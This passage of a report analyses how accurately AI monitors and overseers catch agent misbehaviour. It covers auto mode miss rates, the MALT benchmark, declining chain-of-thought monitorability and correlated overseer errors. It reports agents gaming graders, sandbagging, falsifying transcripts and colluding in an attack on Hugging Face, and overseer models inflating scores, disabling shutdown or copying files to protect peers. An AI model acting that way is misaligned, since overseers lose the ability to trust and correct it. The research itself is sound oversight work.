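Possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one in a million predictors in any group is dangerous, and training multiplies this share by at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

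How reassuring the inequality is depends on the values of *C* and *R*. The paper argues that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false estimates, and that *C* is small because training never rewards such coordination. Both claims are plausible, but neither value has been measured. The result also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement by Bengio's nonprofit, presents the work as a foundation and proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The method for separating claims from facts, an essential part of the work, so far exists only as a set of requirements.

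In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Raymond D objected that the paper draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. If someone trains a classifier to rate chess moves and then plays whichever move it rates highest, the classifier has become a chess player, although nothing in the model has changed. One reply was that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about some result, even if people try to prevent it. A truthful predictor chooses its answers by a standard that doesn't depend on what people will do with them.

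This reply is fairly convincing for a guardrail, where the predictor answers a narrow question about harm and fixed code acts on the answer. The reply is weaker if the predictor also has to plan an investigation, because following its plans step by step would make the whole system behave like an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it.

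A predictor that sees only the transcript would also lack any facts the transcript leaves out, as any other reader would. The 2026 design allows for this by putting any necessary agency into separate code that people can audit and that can call on other tools. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio agreed that the approach is more consistent with agency than people had appreciated, and said he could have communicated this better. Such an overseer might still investigate with some autonomy, but if someone can build it, it would improve on an ordinary agent because the part that judges the evidence would have no stake in the outcome.

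The guardrail may be expensive to build. The 2025 paper requires it to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so it would have to match the best agents. Another participant in the forum discussion suggested that agency probably helps a system achieve more with the same computing power. If so, a developer who avoids agency might need more computing power to reach the same ability.

### Proofs instead of judgement

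Formal verification takes judgement out of the checking. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must do, and a proof that the program satisfies it for every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. A proof checker then verifies each step. The checker is an ordinary and often quite small program that has no goals and makes no choices. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, so the coding agent that fixes invoice dates could supply one along with its code, and the checker would reject it if it had a gap.

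A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is right. If the firm specifies that invoices must put the month before the day, no proof will show that its British customers read dates the other way round. Much of what an overseer has to judge is also hard to specify. Bengio and colleagues write that it appears impossible to state formally the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every case, and they compare the difficulty to writing laws without loopholes. Their guardrail would consider several interpretations of an ambiguous rule, whereas a proof needs a single exact one.

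Proofs are also about programs, and agents do many things besides write them. No proof can show that a user wanted her colleagues' branches deleted. Formal verification is therefore most useful for strengthening fixed limits, which leaves fewer cases for an overseer to judge. For example, a firm might be able to prove that its sandbox never lets a command reach the password file. If the assumptions about the hardware and the surrounding software hold, this guarantee applies however capable the agent is and whatever it is trying to do.

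### When oversight justifies more autonomy

An overseer can also change how much freedom people give the worker agent. Before Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026), users who wanted protection had to approve most commands themselves. This kept them from starting a large task and walking away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps.

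Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading files and editing those in the project folder. A language model checks the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reconsiders it with written reasoning. On real traffic from employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut that to 0.4%, so users are interrupted far less often, but it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

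Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because it comes from real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

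The main published reason for making auto mode the default is that people hardly reviewed commands. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, probably in part because of approval fatigue, although they rejected 39% of Claude's plans. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

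The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers would probably be more careful with a database they depend on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Greater care would have to make an enormous difference to reverse that result.

Another published result is weaker evidence for the monitor than it appears. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with malicious instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even without any permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to prevent.

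Whether auto mode increases autonomy depends on what the user did before. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and auto mode adds a check for those users. It also suspends the broad rules that would let commands skip the monitor. Users who read every command, however, lose that review. Anthropic acknowledges that this is "arguably a regression" for them and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, but a default also applies to people who never see that advice.

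Auto mode also encourages people to use agents more. Anthropic promotes it as a way to leave agents running for hours, and reports that its customer Nuro has research agents working overnight. Users on team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more code changes. Users wanted this extra output, but if the monitor's miss rate stays the same, it will miss more problems in total.

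### A test for net risk

An overseer can therefore make each action safer while increasing the total harm. Let *d* be the share of harm that the overseer prevents, as before. Let *k* be the factor by which its presence multiplies autonomous activity, and let *o* be the harm that the overseer itself causes, as a fraction of the original harm. The total risk, compared with the original, is

*k*(1 − *d*) + *o*,

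and risk falls only if this is below 1.

Suppose an overseer prevents 80% of harm and adds harm equal to 10% of the original level, so *d* = 0.8 and *o* = 0.1. If activity triples, total harm is 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 times the original level, a 30% reduction. If activity rises fivefold, total harm is 5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.1 times the original level, which is 10% more than without the overseer. Total harm is unchanged if activity rises to 4.5 times its original level.

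The result is sensitive to *d*. If the overseer prevents only 60% of harm, activity can grow just 2.25 times before the benefit is gone. The test assumes that new activity is as risky as existing activity and that the overseer's own harm stays fixed. Both assumptions may be too optimistic. People who trust an overseer may give agents more dangerous tasks, and an overseer that checks more actions has more chances to make mistakes. If its own harm grew in proportion to activity, the threefold increase in activity would give 0.9 instead of 0.7.

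Auto mode's published figures are enough to apply the test roughly. Besides the experiment, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The table leaves out any harm that the monitor itself causes and counts every missed action as equally harmful. It also includes a hypothetical reviewer who misses only 5% of dangerous actions.

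| What auto mode replaces | Failures before and after | Change in activity that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% and 17% of overeager actions | 5.9 times |
| Testers in the experiment | 910 and 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands | 7.8 times |
| Manual approval in flagged sessions | 6.3% and 2.4% of sessions | 2.6 times |
| A careful reviewer (hypothetical) | 5% and 17% of dangerous actions | 0.3 times |

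Auto mode almost certainly reduces risk for a user who checked nothing, unless she starts running many more agents. It immediately increases risk for a careful reviewer, who would have to cut her agents' activity by about 70% to return to her original level of risk. Most users are probably much closer to the first case than the second.

The figure from flagged sessions leaves the least room for growth and is the hardest to interpret, because users chose their own mode and the safety systems may not have flagged sessions in both modes equally often. A 25% rise in activity would be well within the limit, but the 25% refers to finished code changes, and agents that run unattended for hours may take many more actions per change.

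Firms and outsiders may also disagree about which risk to measure. In the example with fivefold activity, total harm rises by 10%, but harm per unit of work falls by 78%. A firm that values the extra work could reasonably call this a success. A customer whose data the agents might leak gains much less from the extra work, so the total matters more to her.

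## How accurately AI overseers detect misbehaviour

How much harm an overseer prevents depends first on how much misbehaviour it detects. An overseer that flagged every transcript would miss nothing, but people would then have to read all the transcripts themselves. Claims about an overseer's accuracy therefore need to give both the share of misbehaviour it catches and the share of good conduct it flags by mistake.

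### Detection rates, false alarms and thresholds

An overseer's detection rate is the share of misbehaviour it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable conduct it flags. Many monitors produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and the people who run them choose a threshold, the lowest score that counts as a flag.

Suppose the software firm tests a monitor on 100 runs in which its coding agent misbehaved and 1,000 in which it behaved well. With the threshold at 5 out of 10, the monitor flags 90 of the bad runs and 50 of the good ones, so its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. With the threshold at 8, the same monitor flags 70 bad runs and 10 good ones, for rates of 70% and 1%. Raising the threshold results in 40 fewer false alarms but 20 more misses, so a detection rate means very little without the false-alarm rate that goes with it.

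Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% is per action, so it isn't comparable with a rate of 5% per run. A single run may contain hundreds of actions.

### Tests on labelled transcripts

To measure either rate, researchers need transcripts that people have already judged. METR (2025) released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), with 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, found behaviour of interest in 1,676 and judged 1,014 harmless. METR tested its monitors only on this reviewed part. It presumes the other transcripts are harmless but expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. If the mislabelled transcripts contain misbehaviour, a perfect monitor tested on the unreviewed part would seem to have a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

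MALT focuses on two kinds of misbehaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers didn't intend, as when a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty code passes. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, for example by giving up on a bug the agent knows how to fix.

The 103 examples of reward hacking arose naturally. METR found them by investigating anomalous scores, searching for telling words and using automated classification, and people then checked each one. METR found no serious natural cases of sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways. A second model then deleted any mention of these instructions from the written reasoning, because they would have revealed the sandbagging.

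The monitors were ordinary language models with a simple prompt. Each read a transcript in pieces and gave a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Because there were only about 100 examples of reward hacking, chance alone could move the 87% figure by six or seven percentage points either way. METR chose the 5% rate because its staff could check roughly that many false alarms during an evaluation.

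A year later, Hall and Thompson reran the tests with two of METR's original monitors and three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset of risky actions that agents had taken for users outside the laboratory. On METR's transcripts, again at a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system that solved programming problems, but it altered the function that graded its work so that every answer passed. All the auditors that reviewed this run recognised it as reward hacking.

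Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to judge the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have worked, but Hall and Thompson kept close to METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. The older Opus 4.8 did judge the transcripts, so a company that upgrades its monitor without testing the new model first could end up with no monitor.

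### Why sandbagging is harder to catch

Between the two studies, detection of reward hacking rose from 87% to nearly all cases, while detection of sandbagging barely changed. A distinction in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026) may explain the difference. The paper separates three ways in which monitoring an agent's written reasoning can fail. The reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may include the information in a form that nobody can easily understand, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still reach the wrong verdict.

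The most striking miss METR reported was of the last kind. An agent told to make a program run faster changed the clock that the scoring program relied on, so that its program only appeared to be fast. The change was visible in the code, and a comment described it. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A stronger model would probably avoid that mistake, and the improvement on reward hacking is consistent with this.

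A stronger monitor helps much less if the evidence isn't in the transcript. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the monitors detected reward hacking about as well as before but were clearly worse at detecting sandbagging. Reward hacking is usually visible in the agent's code, but an agent that deliberately underperforms may leave only a mediocre answer that looks like a weaker model's honest attempt. METR thinks some sandbagging can't be detected from a single transcript, and that finding it may require comparing an agent's results across many tasks.

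UK AISI found something similar in an exercise where one team trained models to sandbag and other researchers tried to identify them. Neither reading the models' outputs nor prompting them to confess reliably distinguished the sandbaggers from ordinary models. Methods that examined the models' internals were more promising. METR's 78% and Hall and Thompson's 80% come from agents that were following instructions to underperform and often wrote about it openly, so both figures are probably too high for agents that sandbag of their own accord.

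### When misbehaviour is rare

Even an excellent monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 1,000 involve misbehaviour, and its monitor flags 98% of the bad runs and 5% of the good ones. The monitor catches 980 bad runs but also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 good runs. Only about 2% of its 50,930 flags are correct.

This happens because good runs outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so a small percentage of the good runs is a far larger number than nearly all of the bad ones. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *t* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are real is

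*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

The same monitor therefore looks very different in different companies:

| Bad runs per million | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 98,000 | 45,000 | 69% |
| 10,000 | 9,800 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 980 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 100 | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

When agents misbehave less often, a larger share of the monitor's flags are false alarms. If a developer's other safety work succeeds, its reviewers will see almost nothing but false alarms and have good reason to stop paying attention.

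The company could raise the threshold for flagging a run, but it would then detect less of the misbehaviour. If 1,000 runs in a million are bad, making half the flags real would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the rate in the tests. METR reports that its monitors have considerable room for improvement at very low false-alarm rates. One reason is that the monitors scored nearly all runs at 0 or 10, so adjusting the threshold makes little difference.

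MALT is also too small to show whether a monitor could meet such a standard. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would flag, on average, about one of the 1,014 harmless runs. Even a monitor that flagged none of them might have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, which would produce about 3,000 false alarms in the million runs.

If the threshold stays where it is, someone has to sort the flags. At ten minutes each, 50,930 flags would take one person about 8,500 hours, or a little over four years of full-time work. That is far less work than reading a million transcripts, but still more than most companies would pay for, and ten minutes is a short time to review a transcript of a million tokens.

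Another AI could review the flags instead. If it had the same error rates as the first reviewer and its mistakes were unrelated, it would pass on about 960 real cases and 2,500 false alarms. People could check these in less than four months, and more than a quarter would be real. When misbehaviour is rare, most flags can be false alarms, which is one of the better arguments for adding a second layer of AI oversight. The benefit depends on how differently the two layers fail, because a second reviewer that finds the same harmless runs suspicious will pass on most of the false alarms.

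### Measuring misbehaviour and preventing it

Hall and Thompson conclude that their auditors are not a feasible safeguard where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The two jobs differ because an estimate can allow for errors on average, without anyone knowing which verdicts were wrong. If *F* is the share of all runs that the monitor flags, the share that are bad is

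*p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*).

In the example, the monitor flags 5.093% of runs. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate leaves 0.093%, and dividing by 93% gives 0.1%, or 1,000 bad runs in a million. The company gets the right total even though 98% of the flags are false alarms.

However, this works well only if misbehaviour is fairly common or the company knows its false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true false-alarm rate were 5.1% and the company assumed 5%, it would estimate about 2,070 bad runs, twice the real number. If 100,000 runs were bad, the same mistake would change the estimate by only 1%. Hall and Thompson's favourable conclusion about measurement is therefore less secure for the rare, serious faults that people most want to count than for everyday ones.

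A company can greatly reduce the time spent on false alarms by having people check a random sample of the flags instead of all of them. About ten of every 500 flags would be real, which is enough to estimate the number of detected cases to within roughly a factor of two. The flags still help people find bad runs, since 500 runs picked at random from the whole million would have only a 39% chance of including even one.

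UK AISI used a monitor to measure how often models tried to cheat in its evaluations. The team revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated its miss rate on cheating that people had found by hand. The team treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. This is reasonable only because the team first dealt with the false alarms. With a monitor like the one in the example, a raw count of flags would have been about 50 times too high.

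A monitor acting as a guard has to be right about each run, and in the example it misses 20 bad ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents did in those runs. The detection rate counts every miss equally, even though 20 rewritten tests are a nuisance and one deleted production database may be a disaster.

### Monitoring agents at work

Laboratory tests show that current models can recognise many kinds of misbehaviour when it is visible in a transcript, so AI overseers have some value. But the tests do not show how much misbehaviour the same monitor would catch at a company. METR says that good results on its MALT dataset are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real-world risks.

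Some of the reasons concern the examples. METR's natural cases are few, and its prompted ones are often obvious. For its main results, METR compared misbehaving runs only with entirely harmless ones, leaving out runs with other oddities. Real work has plenty of borderline conduct, such as an agent reading a file it probably didn't need, so a monitor would probably raise more false alarms there. The proportion of bad runs is also artificial. METR warns that MALT cannot show how often agents misbehave, and without that figure nobody can work out what share of a monitor's flags would be correct.

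OpenAI monitors the agents used inside the company with the layered system described earlier, so that people can intervene before an incident escalates. Layering suits rare events because probes and a reviewing model need little enough compute to run widely, and an investigating agent can spend longer on the small share of cases that look suspicious. People then respond to the remaining cases.

OpenAI tests this system's monitors on recorded incidents, which are real but include only what somebody noticed. It also uses simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to defeat a system. These can cover dangers that haven't yet occurred, but only those the testers think of.

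Audits of current internal traffic are the most informative check, because they can find misbehaviour that the monitors missed in ordinary use, but they are also the hardest to do well. In the example of a million runs, the monitor leaves about 949,000 unflagged, and 20 of those are bad. An auditor who picked unflagged runs at random would have to examine about 32,000 to have an even chance of finding a bad one. Auditors would need AI to examine that many, unless they had another clue about where to look. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's safeguards, including its monitoring.

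Other safeguards can catch what a monitor misses. In the most serious case of cheating that UK AISI describes, a model's repeated attempts to get into the institute's evaluation systems from outside set off a security alert. A company that combines monitors with ordinary security can therefore tolerate a lower detection rate from its monitors than one that relies on monitors alone.

### Whether agents are becoming harder to monitor

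Detection rates also go out of date. Hall and Thompson's newest auditors dated from 2026, but they judged agents from a dataset that METR released in October 2025. The study therefore shows how well new overseers can judge older agents, whereas companies mostly need to oversee new ones.

UK AISI calls an agent monitorable to the extent that others can catch it when it does something undesirable. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* and expected the foundations of oversight to erode unless people intervened. The institute then tracked the properties oversight depends on while testing new models before release. By December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected.

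A monitor can learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers or acts, if the model needs that reasoning to solve the problem. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, GPT-6 Astra needed no written working to solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at controlling the content of their reasoning when researchers told them to, but they could not do so reliably over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models control their reasoning without being told to.

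The institute also ran simulated tests with a monitor that saw only the agents' actions. In the least protected setting, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out successfully broke the rules without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, whose developer the institute did not name, reached 32%, so the trend is not simply upward. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. It refused to take part in 64% of its runs, so undetected violations occurred in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions. The institute still considers monitors useful, though it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

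Developers also report that models' written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the causes. Models could do more without written reasoning if they were better at predicting text after their initial training, or if they had certain design changes. Further training, either by trial and error or on text written by other models, could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, although it calls its measures of both abilities imperfect.

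This would be a serious problem for oversight because better text prediction is one of developers' main goals, and they could not remove the cause without giving up some of that capability. It would also limit how much a better monitor could help, since even a perfect one cannot find information that is missing from the reasoning.

The decline may not be inevitable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, training models to write informative reasoning made them easier to monitor, including models whose monitorability had already deteriorated. It is unclear whether the gains would survive further training, or hold as models become able to do more without writing anything down. Developers would also have to decide that the extra training was worth the cost. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators, which would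 let outsiders follow the trend and give companies a stronger reason to preserve reasoning that monitors can read.

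## When an overseer shares the faults of the agents it watches

A second overseer helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's, and any overseer is more useful if it doesn't have the faults it is supposed to find. Both conditions are hard to meet because developers often build overseers from the same models as their worker agents, or closely related ones. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows what can happen when people have to rely on such an overseer.

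### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit known weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and most wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so they could cheat it. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A handful considered alerting a person, but none did.

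METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders examined the incident. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the 1,300 or so transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it gave them $400,000 worth of free access to its own models.

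Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, did most of the reading. These analysis agents often managed sub-agents, which managed further sub-agents. To find out whether the worker agents had tried to deceive people, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, picked out relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a sample of the others, and wrote up its conclusions.

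The investigators ran twelve searches of this kind on the full set of transcripts. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the analysis for three of the searches. They read many messages and transcript excerpts themselves, but an analysis agent had usually chosen the excerpts.

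### What the investigators could not rule out

METR gives three reasons to be cautious about the findings. The simplest is that the analysis agents made mistakes, and the investigators probably didn't catch them all. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. An early search for deception missed that some worker agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. A later search found 96 such transcripts but also missed some.

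These errors fit a wider pattern. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents do very well on work that is easy to verify, but much worse when they need strategic judgement or must anticipate an adversary. Investigating agents that may have falsified their records requires both, and the results are hard to verify.

The second reason is that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, a worker agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code at Hugging Face, and described the change as harmless. In its account, the analysis agent didn't make clear that this description was deceptive. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it made the error worse by saying the first account might have made the conduct sound too worrying. It pointed out that the worker had approval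 from the other agents, and might have believed it had the code owner's approval as well.

Finally, the investigators had no protection against an analysis agent that deliberately misled them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used for the analysis, had taken part in the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts its share of the activity at roughly 5% and attributes most of the rest to an unreleased research model. The investigators worried that reading about agents working together against the rules might make GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to do the same. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have.

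These problems affect some findings more than others. It is fairly easy to confirm that agents exchanged thousands of messages. The finding that they rarely tried to deceive people is much less certain, because it depends on how GPT-5.6 Sol interpreted their conduct, and it was known to be too charitable. METR says its searches could have missed stronger examples.

It is unclear how many of the errors came from using a model so closely connected to the incident. Nobody gave the same transcripts to another developer's model, which might also have been too charitable. The investigators thought better prompts could have partly fixed many of the problems. Some evidence also suggests that a developer's own overseers can recognise this kind of misconduct. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on some of the runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged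 many dangerous actions. This result doesn't provide a detection rate, however, and OpenAI already knew those runs were worth checking.

The investigators believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors. But they considered a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Using these flawed AI overseers was probably the right decision, because the realistic alternative was a far less complete investigation.

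### When two overseers miss the same case

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 of a company's runs, and two monitors each miss 10% of them. The first monitor misses 100 runs. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of those 100, so 10 runs get past both. But if the runs the first monitor misses also tend to be harder for the second to catch, the second might miss 60 of the 100. Six times as many runs would then get past both, even though each monitor still misses only 10% overall.

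The chance that both miss a case is

*m*₁ × *c*,

where *m*₁ is the first monitor's miss rate and *c* is the second's miss rate on the cases that the first missed. People who multiply the two published miss rates are assuming that *c* is the same as the second monitor's ordinary miss rate, *m*₂.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an equivalent formula based on the correlation between two overseers' errors, *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Applied to missed misbehaviour, the chance that both miss is

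*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The 6% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

The share of cases that both overseers miss can't exceed the smaller of their two miss rates. With miss rates of 10% and 5%, that share is 0.5% if their errors are independent, and 5% if the worse overseer also misses every case the better one misses. In the second situation, the company gains nothing by adding the worse overseer to the better one. Testing them on separate cases would give the same miss rates either way, so the company has to test both on the same cases to measure the overlap.

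### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Researchers have mostly measured correlated errors on exam questions, where they know the right answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. On the first set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

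This 60% is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the monitoring example is how often one model is wrong when the other is. Such agreement matters for oversight because an overseer that would give the same wrong answer as an agent will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

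Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but only by about two percentage points on the first set of questions and seven on the second, after allowing for differences in accuracy and other factors. Most of the agreement therefore also occurs between models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection. A company that buys overseers from two suppliers might therefore get two that are nearly identical.

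*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate, but a clear relationship remained for every judge after allowing for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

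Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A pair of more capable overseers can still miss fewer cases than a weaker pair. Suppose two overseers each miss 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Both then miss 8.8% of cases. If better models replace them, each with a miss rate of 5% but with a correlation of 0.6, both miss only 3.1%. However, someone who assumed the errors were independent would expect 0.25%, which is too low by a factor of about twelve, compared with a factor of about two for the weaker pair.

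All these results come from models that are now old, and mostly from exam questions, which models often get wrong because they lack some piece of knowledge. A monitor may have the knowledge that agents shouldn't delete backups but still overlook a deletion command in a long transcript or accept a bad excuse for it. Such errors could be more or less correlated than errors on exam questions. The studies give good reason not to assume that errors are independent, but they don't provide a number that a company could use for its own monitors.

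### Models that judge their own work

An overseer may also be lenient because the work is its own, even if it would recognise the same fault in another agent's work. This bias, called self-preference, matters especially for coding agents because developers often have an agent check its own code before submitting it.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models judge whether actions from four coding and tool-use datasets were correct or risky. Sometimes the action appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own, and sometimes a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Models more often failed to report wrong or risky actions when those actions appeared as their own. Simply telling a model that it had produced the action didn't have this effect.

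A developer can therefore avoid much of this bias by having the model review its work in a new conversation, which requires little more than processing the material again. Developers usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples that other systems produced. Such a test can miss this bias, so a model that will review its own work in practice may look more reliable than it is.

Some kinds of favouritism persist even in a new conversation. METR's analysis agents adopted the viewpoints of the agents whose transcripts they read, even though the work was not their own. Hall and Thompson ask whether a model can fairly audit another model from the same company, but they have only begun to study the question. A judge that marks its own company's models too generously may be biased towards them, or may make the same mistakes they do. To tell which, researchers would need cases where the judge clearly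 knows the right answer.

### Models that protect other models

The most worrying possibility is that an overseer recognises misconduct or poor work and conceals it to protect the other agent. In *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports on experiments in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models jobs at a fictional AI company. A model had to evaluate another model or manage the files that contained it, and documents in its working environment implied that doing the job properly would get the other model shut down. Nobody asked it to prevent the shutdown.

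All seven models sometimes protected the other model by raising its scores above the level that would trigger a shutdown, disabling the shutdown mechanism, or copying its files to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism in 99.7% of trials in which it had previously worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the files in up to 97% of trials. Some models graded honestly only when they believed people were watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead openly refused tasks that would lead to a shutdown and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

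Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials with another model present and in 1% of trials alone.

The researchers don't know why this happens. The models might be playing a role, imitating patterns in their training data, or applying what they learned about avoiding harm too broadly. They might also have some real tendency to preserve other models. Google DeepMind had earlier found that models almost never tried to prevent their own shutdown once researchers removed language stressing the importance of the task. Dawn Song, who led the Berkeley study, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

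The percentages are weak evidence of how often ordinary monitors protect the agents they watch. The researchers designed the scenarios so that an honest assessment would get a model shut down, whereas a monitor that flags a bad command usually causes only a retry or a human review. This suggests that an easy precaution is not to tell an overseer what will happen to the agent it assesses. It won't always work, because an overseer that investigates may learn the consequences from documents it finds, as the models in the study did.

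The Hugging Face incident provides some evidence from outside such experiments. METR had analysis agents classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and they identified helping other agents as a reason for 21 of them. Some agents also ruined their chances at their own tasks to get information for the group. However, these agents were working together and nobody had asked them to oversee anything, so their conduct shows that they were willing to help other agents, but not that an overseer would conceal the faults of agents it watches.

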